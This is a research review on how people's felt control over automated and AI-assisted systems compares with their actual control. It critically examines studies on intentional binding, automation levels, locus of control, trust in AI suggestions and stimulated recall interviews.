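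However, the people who pressed the button in these experiments both intended the press and moved their hand, while the people who watched did neither. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, separated intention from movement by including a condition in which participants' movements were passive. Voluntary movement produced no shorter estimates than passive movement, but both produced shorter estimates than an external event with no movement. Movement rather than intention could therefore explain Wiesing and Zimmermann's results.

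Intention plays a larger role in the wider literature. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies that used the clock method, found stronger binding for more voluntary actions. But the shift in the perceived time of the outcome also depended on which sense registered the outcome, whether it was pleasant, and how long it took to arrive. Binding seems to reflect agency only in part, so it is risky to interpret a difference in binding as a difference in felt control unless everything else stayed the same.

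Binding is also a poor guide to any one person's experience. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset, and 11 of 20 in another, had average shifts opposite to the expected direction for either the action or the outcome. A researcher might use binding to learn that pilots as a group feel more in control with one cockpit design than with another, but could not use it to certify that a particular pilot feels in control.

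### The illusion of control

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) reports the best-known demonstrations that people can feel control they don't have. In one of them, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket, which had no effect on its chance of winning, and others were given one. When later asked how much they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

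Langer inferred that choice, which is a feature of tasks that require skill, had made people treat a game of chance as if skill mattered. But a selling price is indirect evidence of that belief. Someone who picked a ticket may know its odds are no better and still refuse to part with it because they would hate to see it win for somebody else. The same question applies to how much people bet. Coyle and colleagues note that people bet more when they start the gamble themselves, although the odds are the same.

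In *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students estimate how much control they had over a green light. On each trial, the students either pressed a button or didn't, and then the light either came on or stayed off. They gave their estimates at the end. When they had no control, students who weren't depressed overestimated it if the light came on often or won them money. When they did have control, they underestimated it if they didn't want the result. Depressed students were fairly accurate throughout, which gave rise to the idea of "depressive realism". Jenkins and Ward had already found in their 1965 experiment that people's ratings of control followed the number of successful outcomes and had little to do with how much the outcomes depended on what they did.

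Later studies have cast doubt on depressive realism. Rachel Msetfi and colleagues (2005) found the difference between depressed and non-depressed people only when there were long pauses between trials. Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, failed to replicate the effect in either an online sample or a student sample. In the online sample, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more. The evidence for the illusion of control has held up better, but people don't always overestimate their control. In 2011, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore reported that people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. This pattern would appear if people were unsure how much control they had and guessed somewhere in the middle.

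Software can easily create an illusion of control, because users often can't tell whether a setting works. In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked, and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed did something unexpected. Satisfaction is not the same as felt control, but blaming themselves for a random result only makes sense if people believe they had some influence over it.

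### When a machine helps

Assistance from a machine can change both kinds of control at once, and experiments have found that felt control sometimes falls and sometimes rises.

Coyle and colleagues gave 24 people a pointing task. Two targets appeared on a screen, and each person chose one and moved the mouse pointer to it as quickly and accurately as they could. Hitting the target caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and the person estimated the delay. In three of the four conditions, the software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. At the strongest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

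People underestimated the delay by an average of 17 milliseconds with no help and 16 with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 with medium help and 5 with strong help. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help up to a tipping point without weakening the user's sense of agency. The evidence for this is thin, because only the step from mild to medium help made a statistically significant difference and individual averages varied widely. People's comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help, so noticing it was apparently not enough to weaken their sense of agency.

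It is also debatable how much control these people lost. The help took over part of the movement, but in every condition they chose the target and the pointer went to it.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, handed over more of the decision. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared in its path, the aircraft needed a new heading. The experiment divided the work between person and system in four ways:

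| Automation | Who chooses the heading | Who enters it | Who puts it into effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Low | System | Person | Person |
| High | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

After a delay of 0.75 to 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the change had worked. People estimated the delay after each trial. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, their estimates grew longer and their ratings fell.

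"High" automation is essentially the recruiter's job, in which the system makes and prepares the choice and a person presses the button. In the first three conditions, people pressed the same button and estimated the same interval, so the differences must have come from what they had done before the press. Both deciding on an action and carrying it out apparently contribute to felt control. The full automation condition is less comparable, because people did not press a button and had to time the interval from a light and a sound. At the shortest delay, the level of automation did not significantly affect the estimates.

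Felt control in this experiment fell along with actual control. Berberian and colleagues note that this isn't trivial, because people's judgements often fail to follow actual control when it is unclear who caused an event. Some researchers also think the drop in felt control is dangerous in practice. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, one proposed reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails is that they have lost their sense of agency over it.

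### Help that ignores the person

Wen and colleagues separated people's feeling of control from their input by having a computer improve their performance while ignoring some of their commands. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square on a screen by pressing the left and right arrow keys. Each press turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer executed every command. In the other half, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. Nobody told the students about the help. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 9 how much control they felt they had over the dot.

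Ignored commands should have lowered the students' ratings of control if they judged by whether the dot followed their commands, while the help should have raised the ratings if they judged by how well the task went. At delays of 400 and 700 milliseconds, they reached the square faster with help and rated their control higher, even though the computer ignored 44% and 50% of their key presses. At 100 milliseconds, it ignored almost a third, but the students did about equally well with and without help and gave the same ratings. Only one of the 17 students noticed that the dot wasn't responding to a large share of commands as it headed for the square.

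Wen and colleagues conclude that people infer from success that they were in control. They also found that people still compare what they predicted with what happened. With help at a delay of 400 milliseconds, students did at least as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control. In the paper's statistical model, the help affects ratings of control entirely through performance. The model's perfect fit is little evidence for this, because it has enough free paths to reproduce any pattern in the data, and a more detailed version fits badly. The better evidence is that the help raised ratings only where it improved performance.

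Whether the students lost control depends on how control is measured. Averaged over the three delays, the computer ignored about 42% of their key presses, which Wen and colleagues treat as the reduction in actual control. But the students wanted to reach the square, and with help they got there sooner, so they lost no control over that goal. They did lose the ability to change their minds halfway and steer the dot away from the square, because the computer would have ignored those key presses. A student who never tried this had no reason to suspect anything, and the students felt more in control with the help even though they had less control available.

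This also suggests why help lowered the sense of agency in Coyle and colleagues' experiment but raised it in Wen and colleagues'. Coyle and colleagues measured binding in people who noticed the help, while Wen and colleagues collected ratings from people who mostly didn't. The steering task was also hard enough at the longer delays for the help to improve results a good deal. No single experiment has varied all of these factors, so it isn't clear which matters most. Help may raise ratings even when people are aware of it, since *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people and machines, cites a study in which ratings followed performance even when people knew that outside factors were largely responsible for it.

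### Giving a computer an instruction

People increasingly tell a computer what they want and leave the rest to it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) tested how much control people feel when they do this in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. They adapted a 2014 experiment by Roland Pfister and colleagues in which one person, the leader, pressed a button to prompt another, the follower, to press one too. In the 2014 experiment, leaders showed binding for the follower's action but not for its outcome.

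In each trial of Didion and colleagues' first online experiment, the participant pressed a key, a beep sounded, a synthetic voice named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. The gaps between events ranged from 200 or 300 milliseconds to 700, and after each trial the participant estimated the length of one gap. In the "specific" condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their direction. In the "general" condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

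Didion and colleagues analysed data from 35 people. Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the beep it caused, which indicates binding. They showed no significant error for the gap between the beep and the voice, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement, so binding did not extend past the beep. It made no difference whether their instruction was specific.

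The second experiment removed the beep, so that the voice responded directly to the key press, and gave participants a reason to care about the result. A ghost-shaped character moved left or right and won or lost them ten points. This time participants also gave a judgement of agency after 18 trials, rating from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement") how far they had caused the character to move.

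The 47 people analysed showed binding for the computer's response, underestimating the gap between key press and voice by about 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the gap between voice and movement by about 31 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. A specific instruction again made no difference to binding but made a large difference to the ratings. People who had chosen the direction mostly judged that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they hadn't, whether they won or lost points.

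From the binding data alone, one would conclude that people felt no agency over the outcome, however specific their instruction was, but from the ratings alone, that people with a specific instruction felt strongly that they had caused it. Both measures concern experienced control over the same event. They can differ because people can base a judgement on the rule that connects the arrow key to the direction, which they understand, while the feeling seems to depend more on what immediately follows the action.

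The ratings matched participants' actual control more closely than binding did. Participants determined the direction every time with the arrow keys and had no influence on it with the space bar, but binding did not reflect that difference. The ratings are still odd, because the question was about causing the character to *move*, and a key press set off the movement in both conditions. Participants seem to have answered a question about direction, which decided their points. Winning can't explain their answers, since those who won by pressing the space bar also gave low ratings. But people with a free choice went for the points in 99% of trials, so the experiment can't show whether they would still have claimed to have caused a movement that they had chosen and that cost them points.

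The binding results need more caution than the ratings. Participants estimated only the gap between the computer's voice and the character's movement, not the whole gap from their key press to the movement. Binding normally links a person's own action to an effect, so its absence between two events on a computer is weak evidence about how the person felt. Didion and colleagues also tested the errors that remained after a regression removed the effect of the interval's length. If the regression covered all the trials together, those remaining errors average zero by construction, so a negative average for one gap goes with a positive average for another. The difference between the gaps is therefore better supported than the claim that only one shows binding, although they report that the raw errors in the first experiment followed a similar pattern.

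Measuring time perception online adds uncertainty. *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) compared two online methods, estimating an interval in milliseconds and reproducing it by pressing a key twice. The methods gave different and often opposite patterns, depending on the length of the interval. Didion and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that found online and laboratory results consistent.

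### How often the two measures agree

Binding and ratings also disagree in studies that don't involve computers that take instructions. Kong (2026) notes in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that the two are frequently uncorrelated. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, they were unrelated among both patients and healthy people. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual reality study, tested six combinations of movement and delay and found a correlation in only one, when people moved actively and the result followed after 200 milliseconds. In *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*, the measures agreed only among people with few symptoms of feeling detached from themselves.

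Berberian and colleagues found that the two measures agreed closely in their flight task, with an average correlation of −.84 (negative because longer estimates went with lower ratings). But they calculated it within each person, across four levels of automation that ran from doing almost everything to doing nothing, and a change that large can move both measures together. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the pilot with the strongest binding would also report the most control.

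Didion and colleagues describe another example, an experiment by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall. People who shared a task with a computer did not show the binding that people sharing it with another person had shown, but they did report agency if someone told them that they had caused the outcome. Being told this gave them a good reason to judge that they had caused it, but a poor basis for feeling that they had.

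Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add some friction, such as a pause that makes people consider what they are responsible for, because users may not feel responsible otherwise. They didn't test this recommendation. If people's judgements also depend on success and on what they hear about their role, a pause might just as easily give them time to convince themselves of something false.

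### What changes experienced control when actual control stays the same

Learning that an action succeeded is enough to make people feel they had more control over it. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot past obstacles to a target that changed colour unpredictably. A trial counted as a success if the target was white when the dot arrived and as a failure if it was blue. Successful and failed trials were otherwise almost identical, but people reported more control over the dot after a success. The result came too late to affect their steering, so it must have changed how they judged their control afterwards.

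Bad results seem to lower the feeling of control as well as the judgement of it. *It’s Not My Fault* found weaker binding when an action led to a loss of money. This could matter for responsibility, because someone overseeing a machine may feel least involved when it does harm. People who judge their control by a system's results could also feel secure for years with a system that works well but that they cannot correct.

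The way a person gives a command also affects how much control they feel. In another of Coyle and colleagues' experiments, people had the same control over a beep whether they pressed a button or tapped a sensor on their own arm, since either action caused the beep after 250 milliseconds. Total binding was 43 milliseconds with the button and 109 with the arm, and 15 of the 18 people showed the increase.

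Felt control also depends on how easily people can choose what to do. In three experiments, *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* made it harder to select an action, for example by making the stimulus ambiguous, and people judged that they had less control. An AI system that suggests an answer makes choosing easier, so it might increase felt control while taking over part of the decision. This is a guess, since the experiments didn't involve AI advice. In Berberian and colleagues' flight task, however, people felt less control when the system chose the heading.

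Kong argues that research has paid too little attention to whether people feel that a decision was theirs, as distinct from the action and its outcome. A user of the creative tool in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* described a similar doubt. The tool asked questions and offered possible answers, and all eight participants rated this feature as giving them more agency than their usual AI tools. But after picking from the tool's options at every step, one of them felt no ownership of the final product and was no longer sure of having wanted that result in the first place.

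People can hold on to their first impression of who is in control after control has changed. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, told 24 people whether a person or a computer was operating a virtual character, then sometimes switched the operator partway through the conversation. The study found no evidence that people's beliefs changed with the switch. Participants were judging who controlled the character rather than their own control, but an operator who starts out in control of a machine could plausibly make the same mistake about themselves later. Some people may also be more inclined than others to see themselves as the cause of events, whatever machine they are using.

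## Does locus of control shape trust and self-assessed control?

Two people can use the same machine equally well and still disagree about how much they controlled it. Personality might explain some of the disagreement, and locus of control looks like the most relevant trait. Van den Bosch and colleagues claim that it influences both people's trust in machines and their self-assessed control over them.

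This claim could refer to several effects. An internal locus of control might make people trust a machine less without changing how often they rely on it, or make them rely on it less without changing their trust. It might also raise or lower the amount of control they report, or affect how accurate those reports are. If the recruiter from the hiring example has an internal locus, she might be surer than most people that she runs the selection, or quicker to notice that she doesn't.

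### What the trait is and how psychologists measure it

Locus of control is a person's general expectation, formed over their life, about whether what they do will bring about the results they value. The psychologist Julian Rotter set out the idea in a 1966 monograph. In his theory, this kind of expectation partly determines what people do. Experience with a task teaches them what to expect from it, but when a task is new they have to rely on their general expectation. If Rotter was right, locus of control should matter most when people first use an unfamiliar machine, and less as they learn what it does.

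Rotter's questionnaire places people on a single scale from internal to external. Hanna Levenson later split the external end in two, because believing that powerful people control your life is different from believing that luck does. Her questionnaire gives separate scores for "internal", "powerful others" and "chance", so a person can score high on both internal and chance.

The Internal Control Index, which Patricia Duttweiler published in 1984, went back to a single score. People rate how often each of 28 statements applies to them, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (usually). The researcher reverses the ratings for negatively worded statements and adds up all 28. Totals range from 28 to 140, and a higher total means a more internal locus. Researchers can't tell from a low total whether the person thinks luck or powerful people control what happens to them.

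Whether answers about life in general predict anything about how people deal with AI is something researchers have to test.

### The card game behind the claim

Van den Bosch and colleagues cite one source for their claim, Sharan and Romano's *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (2020). In the study, 171 adult volunteers (133 women, average age 22.6) played an online card game. In each of ten rounds, they saw four cards with numbers from 0 to 9 and guessed whether a fifth, face-down card was higher or lower than the fourth.

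One group of 58 participants played without help. The others saw an arrow pointing to "higher" or "lower" before they chose. The experimenters told 57 of them that these suggestions came from earlier participants, and 56 that they came from an AI algorithm. In fact the suggestions were random, and so was the feedback after each round on whether the player had guessed correctly.

Before the game, everyone filled in the Internal Control Index and a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Afterwards, players who had seen suggestions rated their trust in them from 1 to 5. Sharan and Romano also timed the players and counted how many of their ten answers matched the suggestions.

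Sharan and Romano had predicted that people with a more internal locus would trust the suggestions more. Some earlier work on other kinds of trust had suggested this. Among South Indian people with epilepsy, for example, those with an external locus had less trust in the medical system. In the card game, however, more internal players gave lower trust ratings, with a standardised coefficient of −.274 in a regression that also included the Big Five traits. Sharan and Romano report p = .016 in their table and p = .002 in their text, but only the first fits the t value they report. The coefficient means that a player who scored 11 or 12 points higher on the Internal Control Index, about one standard deviation, would be expected to rate the suggestions about a quarter of a point lower.

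There are several reasons to doubt this result. The unadjusted correlation between locus of control and trust ratings was only about .10 in size and was not significant. The link appears after adjustment because internal players tended to be less neurotic and neurotic players also gave lower ratings, so the two traits' links to trust partly hid each other. Adjusting for neuroticism is reasonable, but the result depends on what else is in the model. With only neuroticism and locus of control included, the p value for locus of control rises to .057. The full model, with all six traits, did not significantly predict trust ratings. Sharan and Romano also tested six traits against three outcomes, and about one of those 18 coefficients would be expected to have a p value below .05 by chance alone.

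The evidence on following the suggestions is even weaker. Players with a more internal locus of control matched slightly fewer suggestions (coefficient −.196), but the result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .083). Sharan and Romano still present it as a main finding.

A larger problem is that hardly any players seem to have followed the suggestions, in which case personality can't explain much about who did. Someone who ignores ten random suggestions will still match five of them on average. The AI group matched 5.02, and the group with supposedly human advice matched 4.58. The scores were also too close together for these averages to be hiding a mix of players who obeyed nearly every suggestion and players who defied nearly every one. Their standard deviation was 1.36, while luck alone would have produced about 1.6 if everyone had ignored the suggestions.

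Players who distrusted the suggestions were also right to, since the suggestions were worthless. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots, notes that appropriate reliance depends on the accuracy of the advice. One player with an internal locus wrote that the suggestions seemed arbitrary. Sharan and Romano propose instead that people with an internal locus blame themselves for mistakes, so they may have distrusted the suggestions to protect their self-esteem. Researchers would need to run the game with good suggestions to tell whether these players are more suspicious of all advice or better at spotting bad advice.

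The study did not measure self-assessed control, as players never rated how much control they had over the game, the suggestions or the AI. Sharan and Romano only propose, without testing it, that letting users customise an algorithm's output might make them feel more in control. Their paper therefore gives weak support to the part of Van den Bosch and colleagues' claim about trust, and none to the part about self-assessed control.

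Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) also misread the paper in *From Locus of Control to Fear*. They cite it as evidence that people with an internal locus trust AI more, and that people in general trust AI less than they trust humans. Sharan and Romano reported the opposite on both points. Their players gave the supposed AI an average trust rating of 2.53 and the supposed humans 2.16.

### Trusting a robot and handing over to it

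In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), Chiou, McCabe and colleagues had 20 people drive a simulated robot through a disaster site to find a victim and then return. Operators could steer with a joypad or click on a point on the map and let the robot drive itself there. For ten of them, only the operator could switch between these modes. For the other ten, the robot's software could also switch if the robot was making poor progress. Each run included a period of interference with the robot's sensors and another in which the operator had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes, so each mode was sometimes the worse choice.

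Operators made five runs and rated several statements after each one, such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time". In the group where only the human could switch, operators with a more internal locus trusted the robot less, with a correlation of −.67. There was no significant correlation in the other group. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people with an internal locus feel solely responsible for the task, which makes them reluctant to trust a robot when they have to decide to hand over to it. A robot that takes the initiative may seem more like a colleague than a tool.

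This explanation is plausible, but ten people are too few to support it. With so few, a correlation of −.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about −.9. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. In the group where the software could switch, nearly everyone rated their trust in the robot close to the maximum (mean 4.71 out of 5, standard deviation 0.26), so there was little variation for any trait to explain.

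None of the 20 operators had an external locus. Chiou and colleagues divided the Internal Control Index into three bands: external (28 to 65), average (66 to 102) and highly internal (103 to 140). Their operators scored between 96 and 127, with four in the average band and 16 in the highly internal one. The card players had an average score of 95.6 and a standard deviation of 11.5, so hardly any of them can have scored below 66. Both studies in effect compared very internal people with somewhat less internal people, so they provide little evidence about people who think their lives depend mainly on luck or fate.

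The robot study is more informative about reliance, because operators could choose how much of the driving to leave to the robot. On average, they let it drive itself 80% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second. Locus of control was not significantly linked to this share, to how often operators switched modes, or to how well they performed. In the first group, operators with a more internal locus of control reported less trust, but there is no evidence that they used the robot's autonomy less. A modest effect could easily have gone undetected in such small groups.

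Chiou and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with telepresence robots, which let someone move around and talk to people in a distant place. Both used shared control, in which the robot continuously blends the operator's commands with its own. In the first, by Leila Takayama and colleagues in 2011, people with an internal locus took longer to complete an obstacle course than people with an external locus. Assistance from the robot also seemed to make very internal people perform worse, but not to a statistically significant degree. In the second, by Acharya and colleagues in 2018, average and highly internal operators performed equally well. But the highly internal operators gave the most commands, and a high percentage of those commands caused conflicts.

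Chiou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that highly internal people want more control and get frustrated when the robot doesn't respond as they wish. But giving more commands doesn't necessarily give a person more control. When a robot blends a person's commands with its own, the person may repeat a command because the first one had little effect. Researchers would have to measure how far each command changed the robot's path to find out whether the extra commands gave these operators more actual control.

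The three robot studies are also hard to combine because each used a different locus of control questionnaire. In Chiou and colleagues' experiment, locus of control had no significant link with how many times operators switched modes. This is compatible with Acharya and colleagues' result, because switching modes occasionally is quite different from sending a stream of steering commands.

Research on other traits gives more reason to treat trust and reliance separately. In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) gave people a medical screening task with automated help and many questionnaires, including Levenson's. Personal characteristics predicted how much people said they trusted automation, but did not significantly predict how much they used it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI assistants, found that more agreeable people relied on the assistant less,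 although earlier studies had linked agreeableness to more trust in AI. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied on the assistant more, despite trusting its competence less. Neither result is specific to locus of control, but they show that a trait can affect trust without affecting reliance, or affect the two in opposite directions.

The largest recent survey on locus of control and AI measured fear rather than trust. In July 2023, Kerbage and colleagues questioned 1,849 people, mostly young adults, in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. An internal locus of control had almost no correlation with fear of AI and autonomous robots (.04). An external locus had a weak correlation (.11), which was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors.

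The survey measured locus of control with only four statements, two internal (such as "I'm my own boss") and two external. The external statements had a reliability of .45, and researchers usually want at least .7, so the survey could have missed a stronger link. People can also fear AI in general and still trust the system they use at work.

### Experiments that measured felt control

A few experiments have measured both locus of control and how much control people felt they had. None of them involved an AI system, and their results conflict.

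Two early experiments in virtual reality found that people with a more internal locus felt more in control. Jeunet and colleagues (2018), in *Do you feel in control?*, manipulated the conditions in Wegner's account of how people infer that they caused something, with only 24 participants. Dewez and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Personality Traits and Body Awareness on the Sense of Embodiment*, tested 123 people, who did movement tasks with a virtual body for two minutes and then saw a virtual character stab that body's hand. People with a more internal locus felt more agency over the virtual body, while people with a more external locus felt more strongly that the body was their own.

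Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, expected the same link with felt control but found the reverse. Men with a more internal locus felt less in control of a virtual body they shared with a partner. The study put 24 men in pairs and set the position of the shared body's hand as a weighted average of the two men's real hand positions. Each man had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the control, and his partner had the rest. After each attempt to touch a virtual sphere, both men rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control.

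Carstensen, Jacquet and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest of these experiments, reported in *Do Locus of Control and Big Five Personality Traits Account for Individual Differences*. Players used a mouse to move a small square, the "Catcher", to catch falling stars and avoid falling circles. After each of 100 ten-second rounds, they rated their control over the Catcher from 1 to 7. In some rounds, the software added random noise between the mouse and the Catcher. In others, it gave the Catcher an invisible extension that caught stars the player hadn't touched.

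The noise lowered players' ratings and the invisible extension raised them, although the extension did not improve their control over the Catcher's movement. Personality mattered much less to the ratings. Among 781 players, each extra point on Levenson's internal scale was associated with a rating about 0.002 higher. Carstensen and colleagues had predicted the direction of this effect before collecting the data, which makes it more credible, but they describe it as small and advise caution.

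| Experiment | People | What they controlled | Link between internal locus and felt control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeunet and colleagues | 24 | Movement in virtual reality | Positive |
| Dewez and colleagues | 123 | A virtual body | Positive |
| Fribourg and colleagues | 24 | A virtual body shared with a partner | Negative |
| Carstensen and colleagues | 781 | A square in a computer game | Positive but very small |

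The large experiment is the strongest evidence, so the best guess is that an internal locus slightly raises felt control. The negative result may be due to chance, because only 24 men took part. Sharing a body might also explain it, since people who expect to control what happens to them may be more bothered than others when a partner keeps pulling their hand off course. If so, the trait could have opposite effects on people who work alone and people who work with an AI agent that acts independently, but nobody has tested this.

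Carstensen and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that players who scored higher on Levenson's chance scale felt slightly more control over the Catcher. The scale measures agreement with statements such as "To a great extent my life is controlled by accidental happenings". The researchers suggest that people who see the large events of life as accidents may take particular notice of the small things they can influence directly. The finding is a problem for questionnaires with a single score, where a belief in chance lowers the score and a belief in one's own influence raises it. If both beliefs go with more felt control, their effects could cancel out and the questionnaire would show no link between locus of control and felt control.

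After most rounds, a fake fellow player told the participant how much control they seemed to have had, and the participant could then revise their own rating. The fake player's view differed from the participant's two-thirds of the time. Participants moved towards the fake player's view 27% of the time, and were more willing to raise their rating than to lower it. Locus of control made no difference to this.

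That analysis excluded participants who suspected that the advisers were bots. When Carstensen and colleagues included them, people who scored higher on the "powerful others" scale were slightly more likely to revise their ratings. The trait may affect how people respond to a machine's assessment of their control, or it may only affect who becomes suspicious. Which explanation is right matters for AI systems that tell users they are in charge.

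Some evidence suggests that the situation influences felt control much more than any stable trait does. Carstensen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people had the power to veto an action. Having the veto raised their sense of agency only in the trials where they used it. If people had a general tendency to feel in control, it should have done so in every trial. The result also suggests that a pilot who could override the collision avoidance system but never does might feel no more in control than one who can't.

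### Does the trait make people more accurate?

None of these results shows that locus of control affects how accurately people judge how much control they have. Suppose two people use a machine that gives them no control in one session, half in the next and full control in the last. One rates her control 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and the other rates hers 1, 4 and 7. Their average ratings are the same, but the second person's ratings follow her actual control more closely. A trait could raise or lower someone's average rating without changing how closely their ratings follow their actual control.

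A higher average rating could be more or less accurate. If people with an internal locus add half a point to every rating, they will be closer to the truth when most people underestimate their control, and further from it when most people overestimate it.

Fribourg and colleagues set each man's share of the control themselves, so their design is well suited to testing how accurately the men judged it. The men generally judged it well, and their actual share accounted for 65% to 83% of the variation in their ratings, depending on the task. They went wrong mainly when they knew what the virtual hand would do. Men with no control gave an average rating of about 1.8 when each man chose for himself which of four spheres to touch, but about 2.9 when both had to touch the same highlighted sphere, presumably because the hand went where they wanted anyway.

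Fribourg and colleagues calculated how steeply each man's ratings rose with his actual share of control, to check that ratings rose with control. Comparing these slopes with the men's internal scores could show whether locus of control affects accuracy, but the study's main result on locus of control is about how high the ratings were.

Carstensen and colleagues also did not test whether internal players were more accurate at telling normal rounds from rounds with noise or the invisible extension. They analysed only how personality related to players' ratings across all rounds. They have published their data, so other researchers could test accuracy without running a new experiment. An effect on accuracy would matter more for meaningful human control than a slight difference in average ratings, because it would mean that some operators are more likely than others to notice when they have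 lost control.

Even a small effect on average ratings could distort a comparison between two systems if different people rate each one. Researchers can avoid this by having the same people use both, as Van den Bosch and colleagues did in their triage experiment. Someone who tends to give high ratings will then give them to both systems, which leaves the difference between the systems unaffected. But this doesn't help an organisation that wants to know whether a single system meets a fixed threshold, such as an average rating of 5 out of 7 for felt control. A system that just misses the threshold with one group of staff might meet it with a group whose locus of control is more internal, even if both groups had the same control over the system.

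## How does a stimulated recall interview measure experienced control?

In a stimulated recall interview, the interviewer replays moments from a person's use of a system and asks what felt outside their control. A rating of 5 out of 7 for control doesn't show this, or which moments the person had in mind. Van den Bosch and colleagues rely on this method for their second claim, that a researcher can use recall to assess subjective control.

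They call the method "simulated recall", but the 2003 John Lyle paper they cite is about "stimulated recall". The recording is a stimulus that helps people remember what they experienced.

### Where the method came from

The educational researcher Benjamin Bloom described stimulated recall in 1953, in a study of what students think about during lectures and discussions. Stodter and Whitehead (2024), in *Thinking again about the use of think aloud and stimulated recall methods*, credit him with the first description of video stimulated recall, but Bloom used sound recordings, and practical video recorders only went on sale in 1956. Later researchers mostly switched to video, and used the method to study teachers, nurses and counsellors. Lyle and others then applied it to sports coaches, who, like teachers, make quick decisions in uncertain situations and can't stop to explain them.

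The human leader of a human-AI team is often in the same position, so the method is an obvious candidate for studying control. But in Lyle's procedure, as Stodter and Whitehead describe it, interviewers ask people what they were thinking. Citing Lyle alone therefore doesn't establish that people can also recall how much control they felt.

### Recording, choosing and replaying events

Haglund (2003), in *Stimulated Recall*, finds it hard to see the method as having a fixed procedure, so researchers have to make several choices, each of which can change what people report.

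Researchers first record the task. In sport, they might film from a corner of the playing area and record the coach's speech with a microphone. *Video stimulated recall reflection and dialogue*, from Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, describes filming lessons with one camera on the teacher and another on the learners. People who supervise an AI system mostly look at a screen, so a screen recording with sound would capture much of what they saw and heard.

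Next, researchers choose which events to replay. Some ask participants to suggest incidents, but participants may not suggest any. Researchers can also pick critical events, or pick events at random, as Van den Bosch and colleagues did with four of the 16 patients in each round. Critical events show how people felt when control mattered most, but they don't represent the whole session. A random sample represents the whole session but can easily miss rare problems. If someone felt out of control at two of 40 decisions, a random sample of four would miss both about 81% of the time.

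Researchers measuring the control someone experienced during a task should hold the interview soon afterwards, because they are relying on that person's memory. NCRM recommends replaying the video as soon as possible to prompt memory, but sometimes leaving it with participants for a night or a couple of days to encourage deep reflection.

Lyle recommended asking people to recall an incident before showing them the clip, because otherwise they may comment on the video instead of remembering the event. Open questions should also come before specific ones, and the interviewer shouldn't press for an answer. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune in which patterns signalled whether the player would win. One boy had learned to anticipate the result correctly, but when the experimenters asked him how the patterns differed, he said he didn't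 know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the signals.

The interviewer also has to separate what people remember from what they think now. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. Some students changed their minds as a result, and when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Someone who has come to approve of an AI agent's decision might likewise wrongly remember having agreed with it all along.

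Finally, at least two people code the answers independently, using categories with written definitions. The simplest check is how often they agree, but coders who mostly use the same category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

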